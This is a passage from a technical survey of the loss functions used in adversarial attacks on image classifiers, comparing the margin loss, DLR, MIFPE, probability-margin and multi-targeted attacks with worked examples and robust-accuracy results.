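Switching target classes between steps does not hinder the attack as long as the logits are close to linear in the pixels. Each step raises the margin of the class it targets, and another class can replace that target only if its margin is even higher, so the loss rises either way. Because the loss rises at every step, the attack cannot cycle between the two classes.

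Real networks are nonlinear, so switching classes during an attack can waste steps. The third class may need darker pixels where the attack has just brightened them for the second. At a radius of 8/255 with steps of 2/255, a pixel needs eight steps to move from one end of its allowed range to the other. A late switch can leave too few steps for this, especially if the step size shrinks during the run. Tramèr and colleagues object to losses that follow the currently predicted class for a similar reason, because the work on one class is wasted if the prediction moves to another. They prefer to fix a target in advance.

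Carlini and Wagner's targeted objective fixes the target class t, but the class with the largest competing logit can change during the attack. The attack pushes that largest logit down, which may let another competitor's logit rise above it. The next step may then undo the first, even in a linear network.

The runner-up may also stay the same throughout the attack and be the wrong class to target. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) sketch an image for which the initial gradient leads towards one class while the only adversarial examples in the ball belong to another, so the attack fails even though it follows its gradient correctly. Their sketch applies to untargeted losses in general, but the margin loss is particularly vulnerable because it gives zero weight to every class except the true one and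 the runner-up.

### The step matters as much as the loss

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number s multiplies both the margin M and its gradient ∇M by s, so every component of the gradient keeps its sign. PGD in an L-infinity ball uses only the signs, so it takes the same steps as before, apart from rounding. Dividing the logits, which fixed cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's experiment, would therefore change nothing for the margin loss.

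This depends on the attack discarding the size of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues came across an attack that kept it when they re-examined a detector of adversarial examples that Hu and colleagues had published in 2019. In the original evaluation, PGD with a radius of 0.1 (about 25/255) succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues found the gap suspicious, since success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They read the code and found that it left out the sign operation, so each pixel value moved by the step size times the raw gradient.

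If PGD steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign, the gradient's size determines how far the image moves. Tramèr and colleagues note that the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the classifier is confident and can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The margin gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. In the running example, cross-entropy's weights add up to 0.0026, so a raw-gradient step on it is roughly 380 times shorter than one on the margin loss. An attack with a fixed number of steps may therefore use them all before it has moved the image far.

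Part of the margin loss's reputation therefore comes from how attacks take their steps. Carlini and Wagner's comparison used Adam and a distance term, so gradient size mattered there too. Xie and colleagues tested this more directly by attacking six adversarially trained models with 100 steps of either Adam or sign-based PGD. Adam was weaker with both losses, and the margin loss's lead over cross-entropy was larger with Adam than with sign steps on all six models, though by only 0.01 points on one of them. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the lead was 1.46 points with Adam and 0.33 with sign steps. The Adam runs also kept the image inside the ball differently, so the optimiser may not explain the whole change.

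The two losses can still give different results when PGD uses sign steps for both, as they did in Croce and Hein's runs on 43 models. That difference must come from the direction of the gradient or from floating-point arithmetic.

### A margin between probabilities

The margin can also be taken after the softmax. The probability margin loss is

PM = p_r − p_y

where r is again the runner-up. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so PM is positive exactly when the logit margin is. Apart from the chosen target and the cut-off at zero, this is Carlini and Wagner's f2, which failed on more than half of the random targets in 2016.

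Sriramanan and colleagues introduced the probability margin to PGD in 2020, adding a term equal to λ times the squared distance between the probabilities of the altered image and those of the original. This term increases as the output moves away from the original, and increases fastest for classes whose probability has already changed. The weight λ falls to zero during the run, so the final steps use only the probability margin.

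Xie and colleagues returned to the loss without the extra term. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

∇PM = p_y ∇CE_y + p_r ∇(−CE_r)

Grouping the terms by wrong class makes the comparison with cross-entropy easier. The runner-up's direction ∇(z_r − z_y) has weight p_r(1 + p_y − p_r), and that of any other wrong class j has weight p_j(p_y − p_r). When the classifier is confident, p_y is close to 1 and p_r is close to 0, so the weights are nearly those of cross-entropy with the runner-up's weight doubled. When the two leading classes are equally probable, p_y − p_r is zero, so the other classes have zero weight and the direction is exactly that of the logit margin.

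| Logits (first class true) | Total weight, CE | Runner-up's share, CE | Total weight, PM | Runner-up's share, PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1, 0) | 0.0026 | 94% | 0.0051 | 97% |
| (2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.68 | 43% | 0.31 | 96% |

In the second row, the classifier is unsure and the attack has almost succeeded. The probability margin concentrates its weight on the wrong class closest to becoming the prediction, while cross-entropy puts more than half of its weight on wrong classes with lower probabilities.

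Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 adversarially trained models from the top of a public ranking, using 100 steps of PGD and the customary radii. The probability margin left a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy and the logit margin on every model. These are some of the results:

| Data set and model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 73.98% | 71.94% | 71.76% |
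| CIFAR-10, mixed classifier | 74.96% | 69.52% | 69.49% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.31% | 57.97% |
| ImageNet, mixed classifier | 67.55% | 59.79% | 59.20% |
| ImageNet, RaWideResNet-101-2 | 51.02% | 51.22% | 49.67% |

The gain over the logit margin was mostly about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and usually more than one point on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, more of them could be the runner-up, and a loss that keeps some weight on the others until late in the attack may be less likely to lock the attack onto the wrong one. The last row of the table also shows that the logit margin does not always beat cross-entropy.

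Their complete attack, PMA, adds a first stage of 25 steps that works on only one of the two probabilities, either raising p_r or lowering p_y. Robust accuracy was lower under PMA than under an earlier attack that has the same two stages but uses the logit margin. The difference was between 0.01 and 0.55 points across all 29 models, so the choice between the two margins matters less once the rest of the attack is strong. PMA came close to AutoAttack's results in about 3% of its running time. Xie and colleagues also attacked five ImageNet models on a million captioned web images. The models kept their original prediction less often under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy, by 3.56 to 11.86 points.

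In their own results, the probability margin was a weaker loss than the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and Xu on 28 of the 29 models under the same plain PGD. On RaWideResNet-70-16, the rescaled cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy to 71.25%, compared with 71.76% for the probability margin. The exception was the ImageNet mixed classifier, where the probability margin was stronger by more than three points.

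The loss also does not prevent saturation. Each of its weights has a wrong class's probability as a factor, so all of them approach zero as p_y approaches 1, just as they do for cross-entropy. Multiplying the example's logits by 10 makes the total weight about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The coefficient of the true class, p_y(1 − p_y + p_r), then rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the attack loses the true-class half of its direction, as it does with cross-entropy. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the whole gradient zero. The extra term of Sriramanan and colleagues does not prevent this, because its gradient also passes through the softmax.

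All 29 models in the comparison were adversarially trained. Yu and Xu plotted logit gaps for only one adversarially trained model, TRADES, and its gaps were far too small to cause underflow. Xie and colleagues' good results therefore do not carry over to saturated networks such as the ballot scanner's ResNet-20. On those networks, the logit margin still has a usable gradient, but the probability margin would need smaller logits before the softmax to have one.

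## How can a loss be made independent of the scale of the logits?

Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction but stops PGD on cross-entropy. An attack loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits would avoid this. Such a loss can be a ratio of logit differences, in which any common factor cancels, or cross-entropy applied to logits that have been divided by some measure of their size.

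### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss together with APGD. Write z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) for the three highest logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −( z_y − (highest z_i among the wrong classes) ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss M, so DLR = M / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in the differences that form the numerator and denominator. Multiplying every logit by a positive number s preserves their order and multiplies both differences by s, which cancels in the ratio. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are also unchanged by an added constant, but they depend on s.

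The denominator is positive unless the three highest logits are equal, so DLR has the same sign as the margin and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is right, z_y is the highest logit and M = −(z_(1) − z_(2)). The gap between the first and second logits cannot exceed the gap between the first and third, so DLR lies between −1 and 0. On a misclassified image, DLR lies between 0 and 1 if the true class ranks second, equals 1 if it ranks third, and is at least 1 if it ranks lower.

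| Logits (first class true) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1, 0) | 0.0026 | −6 | −0.67 |
| (1000, 400, 100, 0) | 0 | −600 | −0.67 |
| (6, 6.5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| (0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 1.28 | −0.15 | −1 |

The first two rows are the running example at scales 1 and 100. In the last row, the classifier is barely more confident in the true class than in the others, yet DLR has its lowest possible value because the second and third logits are equal. A scale-invariant loss does not measure the absolute size of the gap between logits, so its value does not reflect that a small gap puts the classifier close to an error.

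### What the denominator adds to the gradient

PGD on the margin loss already takes the same steps at every scale, because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. If the denominator of DLR were constant, DLR's gradient would be a positive multiple of the margin loss's gradient, and PGD would take the same steps on both losses. Any difference in the steps must therefore come from how the denominator changes with the image.

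For a correctly classified image, let r be the runner-up and c the class in third place. Differentiating the ratio gives

∇DLR = [ (1 − w) ∇(z_r − z_y) + w ∇(z_r − z_c) ] / (z_y − z_c), where w = −DLR

The first term is the margin direction, and the second raises the runner-up's logit relative to the third class's. In the running example w is 0.67, so the attack puts twice as much weight on lowering the third class's logit as on lowering the true class's. As the image approaches the boundary, w falls to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin loss. Croce and Hein describe the denominator as favouring points where the runner-up is close to the true class and the third class is below both.

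The extra term can make the attack less efficient. For the logits (10, 4, 3.9, 0), w is 0.98, so the attack raises the second class's logit and lowers the third's but barely changes the true class's logit.

Scale independence can also help an attack by removing the reward for merely shrinking the logits. If a step shrinks them all together, from (10, 4, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 0.5, 0), the margin loss rises from −6 to −3, although the order of the classes is no more likely to change. DLR stays at −0.67. On a network whose logits are smaller in some parts of the ball than in others, PGD on the margin loss may move towards small logits instead of towards an error. Using only the gradient's sign protects an attack against a constant factor, but not against one that varies from image to image, so this variation is a better argument for DLR than the rescaling of a whole model.

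APGD also uses the loss values to control its steps, so the denominator can change its path even when the two losses' gradients have the same signs.

### The comparison on 43 models

Croce and Hein also tested DLR on 43 defended models, mostly from papers published from 2018 to 2020. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the best of their fixed-step versions of PGD.

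| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step a quarter of the radius | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With a fixed step size, the margin loss and DLR perform equally well. With APGD, DLR is better by 0.93 points. Croce and Hein also compared the two losses on each model, across all versions of PGD and APGD. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They conclude that DLR is comparable to the margin loss but fails less severely.

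DLR's average lead over the margin loss comes entirely from five CIFAR-10 models from four papers. On these, APGD left between about 3 and 27 points less robust accuracy with DLR than with the margin loss, or about 64 points in total. The average lead of 0.93 points over all 43 models adds up to only 40 points, so the margin loss was stronger on the other 38 by an average of about 0.6 points. On all five models, PGD with a step of twice the radius beat APGD, which Croce and Hein take as a sign of gradient masking. They liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

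Later tests on ordinary adversarially trained models favour the margin loss. Yu and Xu attacked 40 models with 100 steps of PGD, and the margin loss was stronger than DLR on 39 of them. Xu and colleagues used 20 steps against seven CIFAR-10 models, and robust accuracy was 1.6 to 2.5 points lower with the margin loss on all seven. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) ran APGD on 19 CIFAR-10 models, and the margin loss was stronger on 16.

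The one large exception among the three is a model trained with manifold regularisation, on which robust accuracy was 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. This model's logits are all close to zero, and Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the margin loss therefore changes too little from step to step to guide an attack. But uniformly small logits would not weaken steps that use only the sign of the margin loss's gradient. Logits that shrink further in parts of the perturbation ball would explain the result better, but Schwinn and colleagues did not measure this.

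Under the L2 distance, which measures the straight-line length of the whole change, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on six models. APGD divides the gradient by its length in this setting, so a constant factor again cancels. In Yu and Xu's tests on seven L2 models, the margin loss and DLR differed by at most 0.3 points.

DLR is therefore best seen as a safeguard, because it prevents a very large error on a few unusual models. It usually performs less than a point worse than the margin loss, but the gap reached 2.5 points in Xu and colleagues' tests and about 5 points on one of Yu and Xu's models.

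### The targeted version and its fourth logit

To attack a chosen class t, Croce and Hein replace the runner-up's logit by z_t and change the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

With the old denominator, the loss would fail whenever the target class had the third-largest logit, because the numerator and denominator would be the same difference. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, with zero gradient. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator prevents this unless they are equal.

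The correction is slight for some targets. In the running example with the third class as target, the loss is −9/9.5, or about −0.95. Its gradient puts a weight of 10 on raising the target's logit, 9 on lowering the fourth class's logit and only 1 on lowering the true class's logit. More of the weight shifts to lowering the true class's logit as the target's logit rises.

A positive value means that the target's logit is above the true class's, so the classifier must be wrong, though it may be predicting a class other than the target. This is enough for an evaluator who wants any error, and AutoAttack includes APGD with this loss.

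### Two or three classes

DLR needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four because it uses a fourth logit. The ballot classifiers in the earlier example have two classes, so an evaluator could not have used either version on them.

With two classes, no loss can be independent of both the shift and the scale of the logits and still give a useful gradient. If adding a constant to both logits does not change the loss, the loss can depend only on their difference. If multiplying both by a positive factor does not change it either, it can depend only on the sign of that difference. The loss is then constant on each side of the decision boundary, like the 0-or-1 error, so its gradient there is zero. Sign steps on the margin loss still avoid the effects of scale in this case.

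### Rescaling the logits before cross-entropy

Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step. They call their loss MIFPE, for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors":

MIFPE = CE( T · z / Δ ), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2)

The program detaches Δ, treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. With T = 1, the recommended setting, the gap between the top two rescaled logits is always 1, far below the 103 at which the gradient underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy of the target class on the same rescaled logits.

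With two classes, MIFPE has the same value for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero if Δ were differentiated along with the logits. Detaching Δ treats the factor 1/Δ as a constant, which keeps the gradient nonzero.

The loss value is a poor guide to progress for the same reason. When the logits move from (10, 4, 1, 0) to (9, 5, 1, 0), the margin improves from −6 to −4, but MIFPE falls from 0.58 to 0.48 because rescaling keeps the runner-up's gap at 1 and pushes the other classes further behind. An attack that picks its best point by loss value, as APGD does, may therefore discard good steps. The damage may be small in practice, since replacing DLR with MIFPE inside APGD lowered robust accuracy from 45.90% to 40.49% in one test by Yu and Xu.

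Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 40 models, and MIFPE gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model. The last column below shows the lowest robust accuracies on a public ranking, which come from combinations of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

| Data set and model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.57% | 82.93% |
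| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 20.47% | 20.17% | 20.30% | 19.16% | 18.95% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 29.60% | 29.22% |

MIFPE's gain over the margin loss was between 0.4 and 2.3 points on all but one of the CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity defences, and between 1.7 and 2.7 points on the three ImageNet models. On most of these models, 100 steps came within half a point of the attacks that need far more computation. On MNIST the gain was at most half a point, and several models stayed more than three points above the lowest known figure, so something other than the loss was limiting the attack. On TRADES, MIFPE kept its advantage when Yu and Xu removed the momentum and the decreasing step size.

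### Why rescaling helps

Yu and Xu attribute the gain to smaller rounding errors, but their own comparison of number formats makes this doubtful. The direction of the gradient could also explain the gain. The table compares the runner-up's share of the weight on wrong classes under each loss, with T = 1.

| Logits (first class true) | Factor 1/Δ | Runner-up's share, cross-entropy | Runner-up's share, MIFPE |
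|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1, 0) | 0.17 | 94% | 47% |
| (2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.5) | 10 | 43% | 96% |

Far from the boundary, MIFPE spreads its weight over several wrong classes. Near the boundary, Δ shrinks, so the scaling factor grows and the gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss. Plain cross-entropy does the reverse. A loss that spreads its weight over several classes early in the attack and concentrates on one later should find more misclassifications, even in exact arithmetic.

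One of Yu and Xu's plots fits this account. It tracks the true class's lead over the runner-up on images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it, while under MIFPE it continued below zero. Yu and Xu attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow near the boundary, but cross-entropy would also stall there if it still gave much of its weight to classes that could not become the top prediction.

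They also argue that the margin loss and DLR are weaker because they discard most of the logits. To test this, they scaled up the logits of the TRADES model until all but the highest few had underflowed. The attack was stronger when more logits still contributed. But scaling also widens the gap between the top two logits. In the running example, removing only the fourth class requires scaling by a factor of about 10, which widens the gap to about 60. At that gap, rounding removes the true-class half of the attack's direction, so the experiment can't show that the missing logits weakened the attack.

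### Deriving the factor from rounding error

MIFPE's T = 1 came from experiment. Yu and colleagues derived a value in 2025 and called the result T-MIFPE. They consider the part of the cross-entropy gradient that points along the margin. After rescaling by t/Δ, its size is proportional to

g(t) = (t/Δ) · (1 − p_max)

where p_max is the highest softmax probability of the rescaled logits. They assume that rounding adds an absolute error no larger than a constant, such as 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. The worst relative error is then that constant divided by a multiple of g(t), so the best t is the one that makes g largest. If t is very small, the factor t/Δ makes g small, and if t is large, 1 − p_max does.

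Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum t*:

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

Here B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) over all classes, S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_(1), and c = t*/Δ. Both sums depend on t* through c, so the equation has to be solved numerically. Yu and colleagues derive separate versions for targeted attacks and for images that the attack has already pushed over the decision boundary. They recompute t* at every step.

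For a correctly classified image, t* is about 1.28 in a two-class problem and about 1.23 in the running example. Both values are so close to 1 that a large improvement over MIFPE would be surprising, and the experiments showed none. Over 30 models the biggest gain was 0.19 points, and most were below 0.1. On the two ImageNet models T-MIFPE was slightly weaker, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. Only this comparison with MIFPE is like for like. The paper uses a new step-size schedule, but its figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match those from 2023 to the second decimal wherever the two papers share a model, which suggests that those attacks were not rerun with the new schedule.

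The same bound suggests that rounding matters little on ordinary models. Yu and Xu found no gap above 10 between the two largest logits on TRADES. At a gap of 10 without rescaling, 1 − p_max is at least 0.000045, and a rounding error of 2⁻²³ is about 0.3% of that. An error this small can flip the sign of a gradient component only where its terms almost cancel.

### Dividing by the largest logit, or using angles

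Schwinn and colleagues built their loss, Jitter, after finding that both very large and very small logits made attacks fail. They divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiply by a constant α = 10 and apply the softmax. They then add random noise to the resulting probabilities and take the loss as the Euclidean distance to the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). Once the classifier is wrong, the attack also divides the loss by the size of the change to the image, which favours smaller changes that still cause an error.

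This rescaling removes a common factor but not an added constant. The logits (10, 4, 1, 0) and (1000, 400, 100, 0) both become (10, 4, 1, 0). Adding 90 to each logit of the first set gives (100, 94, 91, 90), which becomes (10, 9.4, 9.1, 9) and makes the classifier appear unsure. Unlike MIFPE, Jitter does not detach its divisor, so an attack cannot raise the loss just by shrinking all the logits by the same factor.

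Schwinn and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the manifold-regularised model. APGD with cross-entropy left the model with 52.34% robust accuracy. Rescaling the logits lowered this to 18.29%, adding the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Rescaling makes this model's logits larger, so its benefit here does not come from preventing underflow.

Jitter was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 models tested. Its lead over the next best loss was 13.8 points on the manifold-regularised model and between 0.03 and 2.3 points on the others. Tuning may explain part of this lead, because Jitter's noise level was chosen separately for each model on 100 images, while the other losses had nothing to tune.

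Xu and colleagues remove the scale one layer earlier. The last layer computes each logit as

z_k = ‖W_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k + b_k

where h is the list of features from the previous layer, W_k holds the weights of class k, θ_k is the angle between the two, and b_k is a constant. Their attack, SI-PGD, applies cross-entropy to 15 cos θ_k instead of z_k. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two classes can never exceed 30, which rules out underflow of the whole gradient.

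SI-PGD attacks a slightly different classifier, one that picks the class with the smallest angle. If the classes have weights of different lengths or different constants b_k, that class may not have the highest logit. SI-PGD was still the strongest loss in 20-step attacks on each of seven CIFAR-10 models, beating the margin loss by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The margin loss was stronger on models that Xu and colleagues had trained with their own angle-based loss. On a ResNet-18 trained this way with TRADES, robust accuracy was 53.56% under the margin loss and 54.77% under SI-PGD.

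### Softmax layers inside the network

All of these losses act on the network's output or its last layer, so they cannot repair a gradient that vanishes in an earlier layer. This can happen in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and apply a softmax in each attention layer. The layer computes a score for every pair of patches, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that determine how much information each patch takes from the others. If one score is far above the rest, the other weights underflow, and no gradient passes back through the scores.

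Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), measured the gap between the two highest attention scores in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with ordinary training. The gaps were at most a few dozen in the first attention block but reached into the hundreds in the last, well beyond the 32-bit limit. Some of the gradient survives because it also flows through the information the patches exchange and through connections that skip the attention layers.

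They then multiplied the attention scores by a factor below 1 and attacked the altered network. Their full method, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), uses a separate factor for each block and takes ten gradient steps to find the factors that change the network's internal features as much as possible. The table gives robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps per attack.

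| Attack loss | Original attention | One factor for all blocks | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.10% | 59.43% | 58.01% |
| Margin loss | 59.98% | 58.13% | 57.73% |
| DLR | 60.03% | 58.31% | 57.94% |

The margin loss and DLR also gained about two points even though they use no softmax at the output, so the improvement cannot come from the output layer. Running plain PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap.

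The evidence that underflow is responsible is weaker. Dividing the attention scores changes the network, whereas dividing the output logits leaves every prediction unchanged. Jain and Dutta report the altered network's accuracy on clean images, which suggests that they measured robust accuracy on it too. If so, some of the drop may reflect a less robust network rather than a stronger attack on the original. They also measured the large gaps on a network with ordinary training, while the attack results come from adversarially trained ones. A factor of 0.0001 should make the attention weights nearly equal, yet clean accuracy fell only from 87.43% to 86.23%, which is hard to reconcile with the network depending on its attention scores. Testing the altered network's adversarial examples on the original would show how much of the drop comes from a stronger attack.

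## Should an attack aim at one wrong class or at any?

A series of targeted attacks, each on a different wrong class, usually finds more errors than an untargeted attack, even though an evaluator who measures robust accuracy counts any error as a success. The main reason is that an untargeted loss can lead PGD towards a class it cannot reach within the ball while another wrong class is within reach.

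### Untargeted, targeted and multi-targeted attacks

An untargeted attack maximises the true class's cross-entropy, CE_y, or the margin loss. A targeted attack on class t can minimise the target class's cross-entropy, CE_t, or maximise the logit difference z_t − z_y. A positive difference guarantees an error but not that the prediction is t, as with the targeted DLR loss. An attacker who needs the classifier to output t must maximise z_t minus the highest of all the other logits.

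A multi-targeted attack is an untargeted attack that runs targeted attacks toward several wrong classes in turn. It succeeds on an image if any run produces an error.

For targeted attacks, cross-entropy and the logit difference start out almost the same. The gradient of −CE_t is

∇(−CE_t) = Σ p_i ∇(z_t − z_i)   (sum over all classes i except t)

When a classifier is confident, p_y is close to 1, so nearly all the weight falls on ∇(z_t − z_y). In the running example, the true class has 99.98% of the weight when the second class is the target. Saturation therefore does no harm at the start of a targeted attack. Maximising CE_y gave gradients of zero on the ballot classifiers, but minimising the cross-entropy of the other class would have kept a weight close to 1.

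### A runner-up that cannot win

Suppose an attack can change only one number, δ, between −1 and 1, and the logits are 10 for the true class, and 6 + 3δ and 4 − 7δ for the two wrong classes.

| δ | First class (true) | Second class | Third class | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

At δ = 0 the second class is the runner-up, and the margin loss rises with δ. PGD with small steps therefore moves to δ = 1, where the second class's score is still 1 below the true class's. The third class has the highest score at any δ below about −0.86. PGD doesn't get there from 0 because it moves only in the direction that increases the loss, and the margin loss would first have to fall to −4.6.

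Cross-entropy fails here too, because at δ = 0 it puts 88% of its weight on the second class, enough to set the direction. Random starting points help only partly. The margin loss leads the wrong way from every point above −0.2, which is 60% of the range, so two random starts both fail 36% of the time. A run that maximizes the third class's logit minus the true class's, −6 − 7δ, reaches the error from any starting point.

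### One run per wrong class

In 2019 Gowal and colleagues turned this observation into an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart maximises z_t − z_y for a different wrong class t, and the attack keeps any image that the classifier gets wrong. To save time, the evaluator can restrict the attack to the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

The argument for targeting each wrong class in turn holds exactly when the classifier is linear inside the ball. Each difference z_t − z_y is then a linear function of the pixels, which has no local maximum below its highest value, so PGD can reach that value from any start. The margin loss is the largest of these differences and can have several peaks, as in the example. Its highest peak is also the highest value of one of the differences. With K classes, K − 1 runs, one for each wrong class, therefore always find the best attack, whereas restarts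 on the margin loss or cross-entropy find it only if one of them begins in the right region.

Gowal and colleagues estimated how often this matters by attacking a million random linear classifiers, each with one input and three classes. When an error was possible, PGD with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Robust classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so PGD is most likely to miss errors on the models that evaluators most need to measure accurately.

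Real networks are not linear, so MultiTargeted needed testing on them. Gowal and colleagues compared it with ordinary PGD, which they tuned separately for each model, choosing its loss, optimiser and step size by grid search. MultiTargeted had fixed settings and the same total number of steps. With 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image, ordinary PGD left the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model with 44.51% robust accuracy and MultiTargeted left it with 44.05%. On TRADES the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%.

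These gains are modest, but adding restarts to ordinary PGD would not have produced them. Accuracy under ordinary PGD eventually stopped falling with more restarts, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class lowered it further than ordinary PGD did with hundreds of restarts.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 16/255, ordinary PGD made a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers look more robust than a standard ResNet-152, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust. Their developers had trained both models against attacks on random target classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising model has fewer reachable wrong classes, which would make an untargeted loss more likely to steer the attack toward a class it can't reach.

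### Where an untargeted loss does better

On MNIST the result is often the opposite. The table shows the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained networks, with 1,000 steps per attack run. The attacks in the first two columns of results use the same amount of computation, because 20 runs for each of nine wrong classes make 180 runs in total.

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs per class | MultiTargeted, 180 runs per class |
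|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry group's model | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| New model of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Smaller new model | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the networks' logits. If a network is far from linear inside the ball, even a single difference z_t − z_y has many local maxima, and the attack needs many starts to find a high one. Dividing 180 runs among nine classes leaves only 20 for the class that matters.

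To check this, they collected gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images. The more closely a network's gradients align with the same few directions, the closer the network is to linear. The small MNIST network was the most linear of the three MNIST networks and the only one on which MultiTargeted won. The CIFAR-10 networks were also more linear than the MNIST ones. Three MNIST networks are too few to establish the explanation, but the last column supports it, since restoring 180 runs per class removed nearly all of MultiTargeted's disadvantage.

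In practice, an attack on such networks should include both targeted and untargeted runs. Adding the margin loss as a tenth loss gave the 44.03% on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model. On their MNIST model, the mixture was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving 88.36% accuracy against PGD's 88.21%, even though PGD used the same number of steps per run and slightly fewer runs.

### When the highest cross-entropy is not an error

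Robey and colleagues derive the same kind of attack from the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. Even the image that globally maximizes cross-entropy can be classified correctly.

In the linear example, the logits are −x_2, −x_1 and x_1, and the attack can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8. Raising the second class's logit requires lowering x_1, while raising the third's requires increasing it. The two classes are tied at the start, so cross-entropy weights them equally and their effects on x_1 cancel. The attack therefore moves only along x_2, from (0, −1) to (0, −0.2), and misses the error that exists within the limit.

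Treating the wrong classes separately removes the conflict and finds an error for each, at about (−0.57, −0.43) and (0.57, −0.43).

Cross-entropy can fail by pushing the image toward two classes at once or toward one it can't reach. Fixing a target class avoids both failures. The margin loss avoids only the first, because it pushes the image toward one class at a time, but that class may be unreachable.

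The example depends on the shape of the ball. If each input may change by up to 0.8 separately, as under the L-infinity distance, the attack can reach (0.8, −0.2), where the classifier is wrong and cross-entropy is 1.16, higher than the 0.97 at (0, −0.2). The example therefore gives little idea of how often the mismatch affects an evaluation.

Robey and colleagues propose a remedy called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It keeps a separate altered image for every wrong class j and uses an ordinary optimiser to increase z_j − z_y for each one, projecting the image back into the ball after every step. It then returns the image with the largest difference.

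This procedure is very close to MultiTargeted, and the two differ mainly in what their inventors proved. Robey and colleagues' result holds for any classifier but assumes that the attack finds the exact maximum for each class. Gowal and colleagues' theorem covers finding that maximum, but only for classifiers that are linear in the ball, so neither result guarantees success on a real network.

On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time, BETA with 30 steps per class was nearly as strong as AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points higher, and took about a fifth of the running time. Targeted APGD with the same 30 steps matched BETA on one model and was stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. Since both attacks are targeted, these results can't show how much of their strength comes from abandoning cross-entropy.

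Robey and colleagues also attacked a smaller network, a ResNet-18 they had trained with PGD. Its accuracy was 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% under BETA with 10 steps per class. But BETA took 90 steps in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra computation.

### Nine targets against five restarts

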